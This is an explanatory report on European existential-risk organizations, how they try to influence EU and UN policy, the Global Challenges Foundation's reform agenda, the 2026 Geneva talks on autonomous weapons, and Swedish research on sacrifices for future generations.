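# Existential-risk organizations in continental Europe and their work on EU and UN policy

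## The organizations and the institutions they try to influence

Seven non-profit organizations in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Belgium work to reduce the risk of disasters that might end human civilization or damage it beyond recovery. One began as a Swedish government secretariat in 1973, and four started in 2021. Between them they publish research, train researchers, brief diplomats, comment on draft laws and write for newspapers. They most often try to influence the institutions of the European Union, mainly in Brussels, and those of the United Nations, especially in Geneva.

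### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted such risks with "endurable" ones, from which humanity could eventually recover. He classed a conventional world war as endurable, though he did not mean that it was acceptable.

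A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm across several continents, whether or not humanity would recover. There is no agreed cut-off. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions a common threshold of death or serious harm to more than 10 per cent of humanity, but doubts that a precise line is possible or meaningful. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN's disaster-risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the death of 10 per cent of the world's population and admit that the number is arbitrary. They note that other researchers have proposed 25 per cent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The briefing's definition is also narrower than most because it includes only catastrophes from which recovery is possible. Under the broader definition, existential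 risks are the most severe kind of global catastrophic risk.

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe by any of these definitions. Today it would mean more than 800 million deaths, roughly a hundred times the share of the world population that COVID-19 killed. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, estimates that the Black Death of 1346–1353 killed about 10 per cent of everyone alive, and cites an earlier review that put the range at 5 to 15 per cent. The third of Europeans who died made up 5.5 per cent of the world's people, and a similar death rate across the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5 points. China adds 3 more if it suffered half as badly as Europe, but this is an assumption because records from Asia barely exist. The Black Death was not an existential catastrophe, because populations grew back, though it took generations.

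A modern plague with the same death toll might instead cause an existential catastrophe, if the deaths brought down food supply, power and government together and the survivors never rebuilt. Stauffer and colleagues therefore want more attention to how disasters escalate and less to how they end. They borrow three terms from the disaster field: the hazard (here the pathogen), exposure (who and what lies in its path) and vulnerability (the conditions, such as weak hospitals, that make the damage worse). A government preparing for such a pandemic cannot know in advance which of the two outcomes it will face.

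### Longtermism and effective altruism

How much worse extinction would be than a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity depends partly on one's ethics. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument for it is that people count equally whenever they live, that future people may vastly outnumber those alive now if civilization lasts, and that some present choices could decide whether they live at all and how well. Critics question whether merely possible people can have a claim on anyone and whether anyone can foresee effects so far ahead. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, considered what follows if humanity would also recover from anything short of extinction with its prospects about as good as before. On that assumption, preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing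 the smaller pandemic. Open Philanthropy chose to work on both. One can defend that choice by doubting that humanity would recover so well, or by holding that 800 million deaths are reason enough to act without any theory of the far future. The second defence has a practical advantage because a diplomat or a member of parliament can accept it without becoming a longtermist.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around Oxford about 2010, at first largely as a way of comparing charities, and many of its followers later turned to catastrophic risk. EA Switzerland, the Swiss association, defines it as a question, and distinguishes people who start with that question from people who start with an answer, such as a cause they already care about. The movement is small in Switzerland, where the association's *Effective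 Altruism Switzerland* counts around 200 active members. Effective altruists tend to look for work that few others are doing, as two founding announcements from 2021 show. Seifert and Stauffer, the founders of the Simon Institute in Geneva, argued that longtermist policy groups had concentrated on the United States and Britain and had neglected international bodies. The Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam argued that researchers had neglected the general public. This tendency may partly explain why so few organizations do such different work.

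### The seven organizations

The Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 to raise awareness of the largest risks and promote better global governance. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military uses of AI and asteroids. Effective altruism played no part in the foundation's creation, although two Oxford groups close to the movement produced an early report for it, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016).

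The Institute for Futures Studies, also in Stockholm, is decades older than the existential-risk movement. According to its *History of the Institute*, a commission under the cabinet minister Alva Myrdal recommended a state body for studying the future; the government set one up in 1973, answering to the Prime Minister's Office, and made it independent in 1987. Its sociologists, philosophers, economists and others do academic research with a long time horizon and explain it to the public.

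The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance has the clearest roots in effective altruism. Its founders, Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, started the movement's Geneva group in 2015 and developed the institute there as a working group before launching it in 2021. They avoided effective-altruism branding, citing reputational risk and politicization, but put longtermism in the name, partly to keep themselves from drifting away from it. The institute trains and advises diplomats and international civil servants. It has concentrated on AI since 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*.

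The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) was a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland that tried to bring new people into research, mainly through a summer fellowship. The 2023 fellowship ran for eight weeks in Geneva. In 2024 CHERI became Pivotal Research and moved the fellowship to London, mainly because so few people in Switzerland worked in the field.

Pour Demain writes recommendations on AI for Swiss, European and international authorities. RegHorizon's *David Marti* describes it as a Swiss think tank working between science, technology and policy. Pour Demain's relation to effective altruism is less clear than CHERI's.

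The Existential Risk Observatory, which Otto Barten founded in Amsterdam in May 2021, tries to reduce extinction risk by informing public debate. It funded itself at first, and described itself to effective altruists as an outsider with "significant overlap". Its first target was for major Dutch news outlets to publish 25 per cent more articles on existential risk by the end of March 2022.

Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot launched the Centre for Future Generations in March 2021. *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), published under the centre's earlier name, the International Center for Future Generations, dates its Rotterdam office to 2022 and its Brussels headquarters to September 2023. The centre advises EU policymakers on AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. The phrase "neglected risks" in its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) sounds like effective altruism,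 but the plan never mentions the movement, and the phrase alone is weak evidence that the centre grew out of it.

| Organization | Base | Start | Approach | Roots in effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation | Stockholm | 2012 | Reform of global governance | No |
| Institute for Futures Studies | Stockholm | 1973; independent 1987 | Academic research | No |
| Simon Institute | Geneva | 2021 | Advice and training for diplomats | Yes |
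| Swiss Existential Risk Initiative | Geneva; fellowship in London from 2024 | 2021 | Training researchers | Yes |
| Pour Demain | Switzerland | Early 2020s | Recommendations on AI rules | Unclear |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Amsterdam | 2021 | Informing the public | Overlap, separate origin |
| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | 2021 | Foresight and advice for EU policymakers | Unclear |

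### How an outside group can reach an EU decision

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on formally proposing EU laws. Before publishing a proposal, its officials usually invite evidence, hold a public consultation and assess the likely effects of several options. It is easiest to influence a law at this stage, because an idea in the draft stays there unless someone removes it, whereas adding one later requires finding a politician willing to sponsor an amendment.

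The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council. In Parliament, whose members are directly elected, a committee appoints one member as rapporteur to steer the text and collect amendments. In the Council, officials from the 27 national governments go through the proposal line by line before ministers take a position, which normally requires the support of 55 per cent of states with 65 per cent of the population. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a compromise, mostly in private, and Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a goal that each state must write into its own law. The Commission also issues many strategies and communications, which bind no one outside the institutions but often indicate what it will propose next.

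After an EU law passes, the Commission fills the gaps in it with secondary legislation and guidance, and specialized agencies supply scientific opinions. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards at the Commission's request. Company representatives sit on the committees that draft these standards, and a firm that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. Decisions at this stage can make a vague duty to manage risk strict or weak, and few journalists still cover them.

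The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) illustrates the daily work. On the planned European Biotech Act, the centre's staff held a workshop in spring, met advisers of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis and answered the public consultation. They also sit on a civil-society forum for health emergencies. The centre credits this advocacy with helping to make biosecurity a priority in the Act, but that is its own assessment, and meetings and submissions are better evidence of access than of influence. Experience inside the institutions also helps. Jimmy Farrell, who leads Pour Demain's EU work on AI, previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of a parliamentary committee (OECD, *Jimmy Farrell*).

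The centre argues that groups concerned with global risks should work in Brussels because whoever influences EU policy shapes international governance. Companies that want to sell to the EU's 450 million inhabitants must meet its rules, and some find it simpler to apply them everywhere. This argument is good for products but weak for weapons, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Two of the five risks in the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report, weapons of mass destruction and military AI, therefore lie largely outside the reach of EU law.

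### What Geneva offers, and what the UN can require

Those subjects are handled more in Geneva than in Brussels. Almost every government keeps a permanent mission in Geneva, in effect an embassy to the UN's offices there and the agencies around them. A small institute in the city can therefore meet diplomats from a hundred countries without travelling. Seifert and Stauffer gave this as a main reason for choosing Geneva, adding that what happens there "ripples back to national governments". It sometimes does, but diplomats follow instructions from their governments, and a diplomat who finds a briefing convincing may still have to oppose the proposal. Briefings are most useful on new technical subjects, where diplomats have few instructions and their governments ask them for advice.

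Three sets of institutions matter most to these groups. The first is the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which oversees the Sendai Framework, a plan that governments adopted in 2015 to reduce disaster losses by 2030. The Simon Institute used the framework's midterm review in 2022 and 2023 to raise the risks of advanced AI. The second is the International Telecommunication Union, which allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and produces technical standards. The third consists of disarmament meetings. The Conference on Disarmament has 65 member states, decides by consensus and has not agreed on a treaty since the 1990s. States that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, also meet in Geneva, and the Simon Institute's first projects included a pandemic exercise for officials and experts who work on the treaty.

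These bodies differ widely in what they can require of governments. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty that binds the states that have joined it, but it has no inspectorate to check on them. The telecommunication union's Radio Regulations are also binding, while its technical standards are voluntary unless a national law or a contract requires them. The Sendai Framework is entirely voluntary. The Security Council can take decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. General Assembly resolutions, on which all member states can vote, are recommendations except on internal matters such as the UN budget. The Assembly was able to create the new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI, but neither body can give governments orders.

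The Global Challenges Foundation concluded from this weakness, in *12 Risks with infinite impact*, that the greatest threats seemed insurmountable without an international body with a mandate to take decisions. The Simon Institute instead accepted the UN's limits and set out to improve the judgement of the people who work within them.

### Whom to persuade, and of what

The seven groups differ over whom to persuade and of what, and the choice between those two courses is one example. Seifert and Stauffer listed four things that would have to change: the stories societies tell about the future, the design of institutions, the policy agenda, and the way officials make decisions. They started with the last, expecting better decisions to lead to changes in the other three. The foundation in Stockholm starts with institutions, which means persuading governments to give up some authority. A philosopher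 at the Institute for Futures Studies may want to settle what the living owe to people who do not yet exist before trying to persuade anyone. CHERI needed to convince only a few talented students to change careers, whereas Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations have to convince legislators that a particular clause is workable.

The Existential Risk Observatory starts with the public, and the disagreement is sharpest over this approach. Seifert and Stauffer warned that drawing a lot of attention "can easily backfire" for an organization without the capacity to handle it, and they ruled out advocacy campaigns for the foreseeable future. The Existential Risk Observatory expected that some others in the field might have similar worries, and it looked at how social-media users responded to existing books and articles on existential risk. It saw little panic, passivity or politicization.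 This check can detect alarmed readers, but it would probably miss what a Geneva diplomat fears more, which is that the issue turns partisan some years later and no government can then make concessions on it.

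## The Global Challenges Foundation and the case for reforming world institutions

László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022) made his fortune on the stock market and used part of it to fund work on how the world makes decisions. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he began a law degree after the Second World War, switched to art because it was the politically safest subject, and worked as a professional illusionist before fleeing Hungary for Sweden in 1956. In 2009 he published *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, a book on the gravest threats to humanity and possible ways to overcome them. In 2012 he set up the foundation with a gift of 500 million Swedish kronor.

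### The argument for reform

Szombatfalvy starts from the claim that the largest risks cross borders, so no government can protect its people alone. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the foundation's latest report (Denton, Rockström and colleagues, 2026), describes one such risk. Meltwater from Greenland's ice sheet changes the density of the Labrador Sea, which disturbs the Atlantic currents that shape weather across half the planet and in turn changes distant rainforests and monsoons. Few people would dispute Szombatfalvy's premise, but it does not show that every such risk needs a worldwide body. Russia and the United States hold over 90 per cent of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons, and an agreement between the two governments would make everyone safer.

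The foundation claims that present institutions cannot manage these risks. According to Participedia, an online database of public-participation projects, the foundation sees two barriers: people have underestimated the problems because they analysed them poorly, and the international political system has not adapted to a global world. There is good evidence that these institutions are failing. Countries have met about a tenth of the hundreds of environmental targets they have agreed on, and deadlock among the permanent members of the Security Council weakened the response to chemical attacks in Syria.

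The foundation concludes from this that the institutions must change, but that follows only if their design causes the failure. Governments may instead be unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices, in which case a new body with the same members might do no better. Denton and colleagues give both explanations in their overview of ecological collapse, citing fragmented and poorly enforced rules as well as a lack of collective will. A defender of the foundation can answer that design affects will, because a government may accept limits on its own weapons or emissions only if inspectors can show that its rivals are keeping to theirs. This answer is plausible for arms control, but less so where governments already know who is breaking a promise and do nothing.

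### The early reports and the car-crash comparison

The foundation began with the first barrier, public ignorance of the risks. Its 2015 report described twelve risks with "potentially infinite" impact, meaning they could end civilization or humanity. The foundation acknowledged that the report was based on Szombatfalvy's own work. Dennis Pamlin managed the project and wrote most of the text, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute helped work out how to select them.

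The report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote for the foundation in 2016 became known mainly for one comparison. According to a full-page quotation in it, if human extinction had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, a typical person would be over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier 2016), an article for *Fortune*, reported that one American in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, which is about 0.011 per cent. With the same chance of extinction, the ratio for Americans would be about nine. The report's lower ratio may reflect the worldwide rate of road deaths, which is higher than the American rate.

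An extinction risk of 0.1 per cent every year would compound to about 9.5 per cent over a century. The chance of surviving each year would be 0.999, so the chance of surviving a hundred years would be 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. Adding the annual risks gives 10 per cent, which is slightly too high because it assumes humanity is certain to survive long enough to face each year's risk.

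The 0.1 per cent came from the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. To compare the cost of cutting emissions now with damage that might come centuries later, Stern had to decide how much weight to give the welfare of people not yet born. He held that their welfare matters as much as ours, and that the only reason to give it less weight was that they might never exist. To account for this in the model, he assumed a 0.1 per cent chance each year that humanity would end. Welfare a century away then counts for 90.5 per cent as much as welfare today.

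An assumption of this kind keeps future welfare from counting either fully or hardly at all, and an economist can judge it by whether the model's conclusions survive a change in it. An estimate has to answer to evidence about how often something happens. Car deaths supply plenty of that evidence, since tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year. Human extinction has never happened, so no record could have told Stern that 0.1 per cent was too high or too low. The comparison depends entirely on which number one assumes:

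| Assumed chance of extinction per year | Chance over a century | Ratio to an American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.4 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 94 |

With the lowest of these figures, the car crash becomes the slightly more likely death.

*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) showed how the assumption came to be presented as fact. The 2016 report described the 0.1 per cent figure as "suggested" by Stern in its main text and as an estimate in the full-page quotation, and *The Atlantic* built an article around it on 29 April. A critic on Tumblr then traced the figure back to Stern. The Global Priorities Project, one of the two Oxford groups behind the report, conceded the point in an erratum that linked to the critic. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, it did so within days of the report's release. *The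 Atlantic* also corrected its article, but its correction note misprinted the probability as .01 instead of .001.

Sandman, a risk communication consultant, thinks the error does little harm to the report's main point. People wear seat belts even though they will probably never need them, and by the same reasoning governments should take precautions against unlikely catastrophes. This is a fair argument for taking precautions, but a government deciding how much to spend on them needs at least a rough probability, and the erratum took away the only one most readers had seen.

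### The New Shape Prize

In 2016 the foundation turned to the second barrier and offered a prize for new ways of making decisions about global catastrophic risks. Entrants had to design a general model of decision-making rather than a solution to a single problem such as climate change. Major states had to be able to accept the model within the foreseeable future, and it could limit national sovereignty only as far as necessary to stop one country's decisions from seriously harming others. People from 122 countries sent in more than 2,700 entries. InDepthNews (2017) reported that a jury would cut a long list to a short one and the finalists would present their ideas in Stockholm. The organizers hoped to name the winners in November 2017 but did so in May 2018.

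They chose three proposals. Natalie Samarasinghe, then head of Britain's United Nations Association, proposed that the UN gradually hand over much of its work to others and concentrate on global threats. Soushiant Zanganehpour, a Canadian entrepreneur, proposed using AI to support public deliberation on global questions. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff proposed a thorough revision of the UN Charter, including replacing the Security Council with an executive council that has no vetoes. This last proposal seems hard to reconcile with the foundation's own rule, since the five permanent members would have to give up the veto voluntarily.

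No government or UN body has adopted any of the three models. Work on the Charter proposal has continued the longest. Lopez-Claros and his co-authors turned it into a book, which Cambridge University Press published in 2020, and he went on to lead the Global Governance Forum, a small group that campaigns for Charter reform with the foundation's support.

### From the prize to partners

The foundation kept publishing reports alongside the prize. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Annual Report 2018* (2018) has a separate chapter on who governs each risk, including pandemics, volcanic eruptions, solar geoengineering and risks not yet known. Since then the foundation has worked largely through partner organizations. For example, it funded research on sustainable population at the Institute for Futures Studies and works with the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank exploring the idea of a Global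 Climate and Nature Council.

Its main scientific partner is the Earth Commission, an international group of researchers who try to work out how much pressure the planet can take. They set "safe" limits, meant to keep ice sheets, forests and oceans from tipping into a new state, and "just" limits, meant to prevent serious harm to people before that point. The commission's chairs, Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström, also want to change international law, which treats the high seas and some other areas outside national territory as a common concern. They would extend this status to systems on which the whole planet depends, such as the atmosphere and the ice sheets. Brazil and Indonesia would probably object if the status came to cover their rainforests.

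### *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*

On 15 December 2025 the foundation published its latest report. Denton and Rockström wrote the opening chapter, and five other specialists each covered one risk.

| Risk | Author | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Manjana Milkoreit, University of Oslo | Early-warning systems; representation of future generations in parliaments and courts |
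| Ecological collapse | David Obura, chair of the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity | A larger share of power for Africa, Asia and Latin America; local adaptation based on nature |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Wilfred Wan, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Shared understandings of what counts as escalation; hotlines and advance notice |
| Military AI | Denise Garcia, Northeastern University | Confidence-building measures, transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards and outside oversight |
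| Asteroids | Romana Kofler, UN Office for Outer Space Affairs | Continued cooperation on detection and deflection |

Three of the foundation's staff conclude by calling for institutions that deal with connected risks together, courts and treaties that powerful states respect even when it is inconvenient, and more influence for poorer countries, including through reform of the Security Council. Most of these recommendations don't specify which government should act or by when, so it will be hard to tell in five years whether anyone followed them.

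The foundation's announcement, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), stresses that all the authors agree on the need for better global governance. Their agreement is weak evidence of that need, because the foundation chose them, and Denton, Rockström and Wan belong to organizations that it counts among its partners.

Kofler's chapter on asteroids describes institutions that worked. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. By 29 January 2025 astronomers had put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at 1.3 per cent. This was above the 1 per cent threshold for an international warning, so the UN's space office notified every member state, for the first time since the General Assembly endorsed the arrangement. A group of space agencies met to discuss planning a deflection mission and decided it was too early. The probability rose to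 3.1 per cent and then, with more observations, fell to 0.004 per cent by 24 February.

The foundation's staff contrast the asteroid warning system with the lack of a comparable one for the collapse of the Atlantic currents, which they consider far more likely than an asteroid strike. This gap supports their case for reform, but the asteroid system also counts against the broad claim that present institutions cannot manage global risks. Governments built it inside an existing UN committee, without creating a new world authority. They could do so because no country gains from an asteroid strike and watching the sky costs little. Agreeing to cut emissions or give up a weapon is harder because governments have more to lose.

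### Military AI and the Geneva decision of November 2026

Military AI is a harder case for reform because the states that would have to accept rules are developing the weapons. In *Forward*, the foreword to the foundation's report, Orback (2026) calls for a legally binding instrument on the development and use of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British partner of the foundation, also campaigns for such an instrument.

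Governments have discussed such weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary and blinding laser weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it over several sessions. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

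After five days and a night of talks in Geneva, the parties agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries refused to accept "negotiate". Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states may use under regulation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

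The Geneva decision only partly meets the foundation's recommendations. Governments have agreed to write a text but have left open whether it will be binding, as Orback chiefly demanded. The decision also covers only part of Garcia's concerns. Garcia writes mostly about decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to a commander who formally remains in charge but may have little time to question the advice. Garcia considers the use of AI in nuclear command the gravest danger, because faulty warnings and shorter decision times could push leaders into a launch. A process on autonomous weapons need not address either subject. The decision also does not set up the permanent body or the transparency measures that Garcia recommends.

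Garcia's diagnosis has held up better than the remedies. Garcia warned before the conference that the consensus rule made breakthroughs hard to achieve, and the dispute over a single verb supports this. The alternative Garcia describes is to move the talks to the General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough. Enough states would probably vote in favor, since 165 supported a resolution on military AI in November 2024 and only two opposed it, but the major military powers might then stay away. Dozens of governments and a worldwide campaign had pressed for rules for years before the decision, and nothing published so far shows that the foundation's report changed any government's position.

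### Whether reform has a route to adoption

The Geneva talks also illustrate the main objection to the foundation's approach, which is that new institutions would need the approval of the states whose disagreements paralyse the present ones. The foundation supports a coalition that wants to use Article 109 of the UN Charter, which allows two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council to call a conference to review the Charter. No permanent member can veto the conference, but any change it proposes takes effect only after two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members, have ratified it. Governments have never called such a conference.

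The foundation's staff accept that change on this scale is slow and hard. They argue in Denton and colleagues that it happens on "parallel tracks", with some institutions adapting from within while new networks and coalitions of willing states try out alternatives alongside them and gradually change what seems possible. The foundation sees its task as supporting those experiments and connecting them with decision-makers.

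Two precedents partly support this reply. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Four of the five permanent members did not vote in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965. In the 1990s, after talks on landmines under the conventional-weapons treaty produced only weak limits, Canada and other states negotiated a separate treaty banning them. More than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The ban has proved less secure than its supporters hoped, as five EU members that border Russia have recently left the treaty.

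Both precedents have limits that matter for the largest risks. The permanent members kept their vetoes when the Council was enlarged. The landmine ban saved lives even without the great powers, because a field in Mozambique is safer once Mozambique and its neighbours stop laying mines. Rules on AI in nuclear command would achieve almost nothing without the nine states that have nuclear weapons. A coalition of willing states can still develop definitions and inspection methods for those nine to use later, but it cannot make them want to do so.

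## The Institute for Futures Studies and Swedish research on future generations

In 1973 Sweden set up an office under the prime minister to study the long term, partly on behalf of people not yet born. The Global Challenges Foundation wants something similar at the UN. The Swedish office lost its position under the prime minister within a decade, and its successor, the Institute for Futures Studies, does academic research. Some of that research examines when living people will make sacrifices for later generations, which matters for any plan to reform institutions.

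### A government office for the future

In 1967 the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences made the first proposal, for a forecasting institute, mainly with technology and the defence industry in mind. The proposal had little to do with future generations. The mathematician Lars Ingelstam objected that futures studies should serve the public interest, by which he meant the long-term creation of a socialist society. The Liberal Party wanted an institute independent of both business and government planners.

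American military think tanks had developed the main forecasting methods, and multinational companies had taken an interest in them. As Andersson (2006) recounts in *Choosing Futures*, Olof Palme, the Social Democratic prime minister, wanted Swedish research on the future because he feared that if a few powerful interests monopolized the field, people in small countries would come to believe that their own development was already settled. In May 1971 he asked a group of scholars led by Alva Myrdal to work out an alternative to "evil futurology".

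The group distrusted its own authority. The historian Birgitta Odén was uneasy about a few top scholars deciding what the future should contain, and Myrdal worried about "future dictators". They wanted researchers to describe several possible futures so that citizens could choose between them. They argued that a democratic state has a special duty to its weakest groups, and that the unborn are the weakest of all because the living do not necessarily act with them in mind. This duty is probably the best argument for public funding, since people who do not exist yet cannot vote or pay for research. The group limited futures studies to things that politics could change, which in its view excluded major climate changes.

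The Secretariat for Futures Studies began with projects on working life, energy, natural resources and Sweden's place in the world. The Liberals complained that the Social Democrats had built an agency for socialist futures inside their own government. *Governing the future* (Andersson and Keizer, 2014) traces how the Secretariat then lost its role in policy. It had to accept a parliamentary representative in 1975, and around 1980 a new centre-right government moved it to an agency for research planning. According to *Framtidens fragmentering* (Haikola, 2023), its ambitions also shrank. The early projects assumed that Sweden could plan its own future and even influence other countries' futures, while the projects of the late 1970s dealt mostly with international developments that Sweden could only adapt to.

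After the Institute for Futures Studies became independent in 1987, its subject changed with almost every director. The institute lists its earlier subjects as big cities and creativity, then the ageing population, the welfare state and segregation. Future generations became a main subject under the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The government still pays part of the budget, and outside grants cover the rest.

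### The Climate Ethics and Future Generations programme

Arrhenius led the programme from 2018 to 2024 with the philosopher Krister Bykvist and the political scientist Göran Duus-Otterström. Its core team of 33 also included economists, sociologists and demographers, and about half of the team worked at the institute. They studied what people alive today should do about climate change, given that their choices affect who will exist in the future, how many people there will be and how well they will live. Mosquera and Torpman (2024), in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 6*, explain that philosophers have a part in this work because scientists can calculate how much warming a given path of emissions will cause, but cannot determine how much consumption people should give up to avoid it without appealing to values.

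The programme's final report, published with the funder's record of the original grant, *Climate ethics and future generations* (Arrhenius, 2017), lists 231 articles, 70 book chapters, 11 books, six volumes of working papers and 32 workshops. In population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, most results were negative. The work on climate justice reached more practical conclusions. One was that it would be fairer to attribute emissions to the country where people consume a product than to the country that makes it, because rich consumers would then bear more of the burden. But this might also cut emissions less, because a government cannot directly regulate factories abroad.

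The programme's demographers questioned the common belief that everyone has a right to as many children as they like. If every couple has more than the roughly two children needed to replace themselves, the population grows exponentially. Later generations must eventually have fewer children than earlier ones, so not every generation can exercise the right.

The programme also brought the institute closer to effective altruism. Bykvist wrote a book on moral uncertainty with William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who helped found the movement. Another member of the programme, Hilary Greaves, wrote the paper "The Case for Longtermism", which the institute's *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021) mentions as a basis for new work on catastrophic climate risk.

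### When people will make sacrifices for future people

Stern's 0.1 per cent allowed for the chance that future people will never exist. Economists also give future benefits less weight because they expect later generations to be richer. It seems unfair to ask the poor to give things up for the rich, so the more someone expects incomes to rise, the less they should be willing to sacrifice. In *Governing for Future Generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary people think this way.

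In 2019 the polling company Ipsos MORI put the researchers' questions to 4,723 people in four countries. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they cared about the quality of life of people not yet born, how willing they were to lower their own standard of living for them, and how much they trusted their parliament. Each person also rated one randomly chosen policy to reduce either global warming or the national debt. Respondents were told that the policy would cost people alive today and benefit people in the future, and some versions of the question specified the means, such as higher taxes.

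| Country | Respondents | Care about future people | Trust parliament | Confident that the policy would help future people | Expect living standards to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1,084 | 74% | 56% | 54% | 29% |
| Spain | 1,298 | 83% | 55% | 64% | 23% |
| South Korea | 1,176 | 54% | 28% | 64% | 52% |
| China | 1,165 | 95% | 93% | 87% | 83% |

The percentages for care, trust and confidence count everyone who answered 5 or more, so they include people who are only lukewarm.

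People who cared more about future generations supported the policies more, but trust in parliament was more strongly linked to support in all four countries. This seems to be largely because people who trust parliament are more confident that a policy will work. In an experiment within the survey, some respondents heard that the government had reduced warming or debt, while others heard only that it had said it was introducing policies to do so. Except in China, the second group expected less benefit for future generations. Fairbrother and colleagues also found that people who were optimistic about living standards were more willing to make sacrifices, the opposite of what the economists' reasoning predicts.

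Arrhenius concludes in the final report that people care about future generations but do not trust governments to follow through. This is a fair summary of the answers about policies, but when respondents were asked whether they would lower their own standard of living, concern for future people mattered more than trust. A government that wanted voters to accept a carbon tax would do well to show that it spends the money as promised, but that alone would not make people who are indifferent to future generations willing to live on less.

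The results have other limits. Respondents came from online panels, 86 per cent of those in China had education beyond secondary school, and some Chinese respondents may have hesitated to admit distrust of their legislature. Respondents stated their support without having to pay anything. The link between trust and support is a correlation, and it may arise because people who like government action in general both trust parliament and support its policies.

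A later survey, *Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (Fairbrother, 2024), asked people in Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States about ten ways of representing future people in politics. The more popular ones included expert councils, reserved seats in parliament for members under 35, a duty to debate the long-term effects of new laws, and a right to sue the government on behalf of future generations. Respondents disliked lowering the voting age to 15 and making future generations pay for measures that benefit them. Most thought the institutions would make a difference. The climate-ethics researchers were more doubtful and concluded that an ombudsman or a council for the future is not enough unless governments also deal with the causes of short-term thinking, such as economic insecurity.

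### How many people the planet can sustain

The Global Challenges Foundation asked the institute what size of world population would be sustainable. Arrhenius, Duus-Otterström and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Population in the Time of Climate Change*, gave a range of 3.6 to 28.6 billion people. They calculated this with a standard equation, I = P × A × T, in which environmental impact equals population times affluence (economic output per person) times technology (impact per unit of output). They set impact in 2100 equal to its 2020 level, used a forecast that output per person will be 4.54 times as high by then, and solved for population.

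If past trends continued, emissions per unit of output would fall to 9 per cent of their 2020 level. The maximum population would then be 1 / (4.54 × 0.09), or about 2.45, times the 7.8 billion people alive in 2020, which is 19.1 billion. If emissions per unit fell to 6 per cent, as in the published forecasts the team used, the maximum would be 28.6 billion. Another method, STIRPAT, uses estimates of how strongly impact responds to changes in population and affluence, and gives a much lower maximum.

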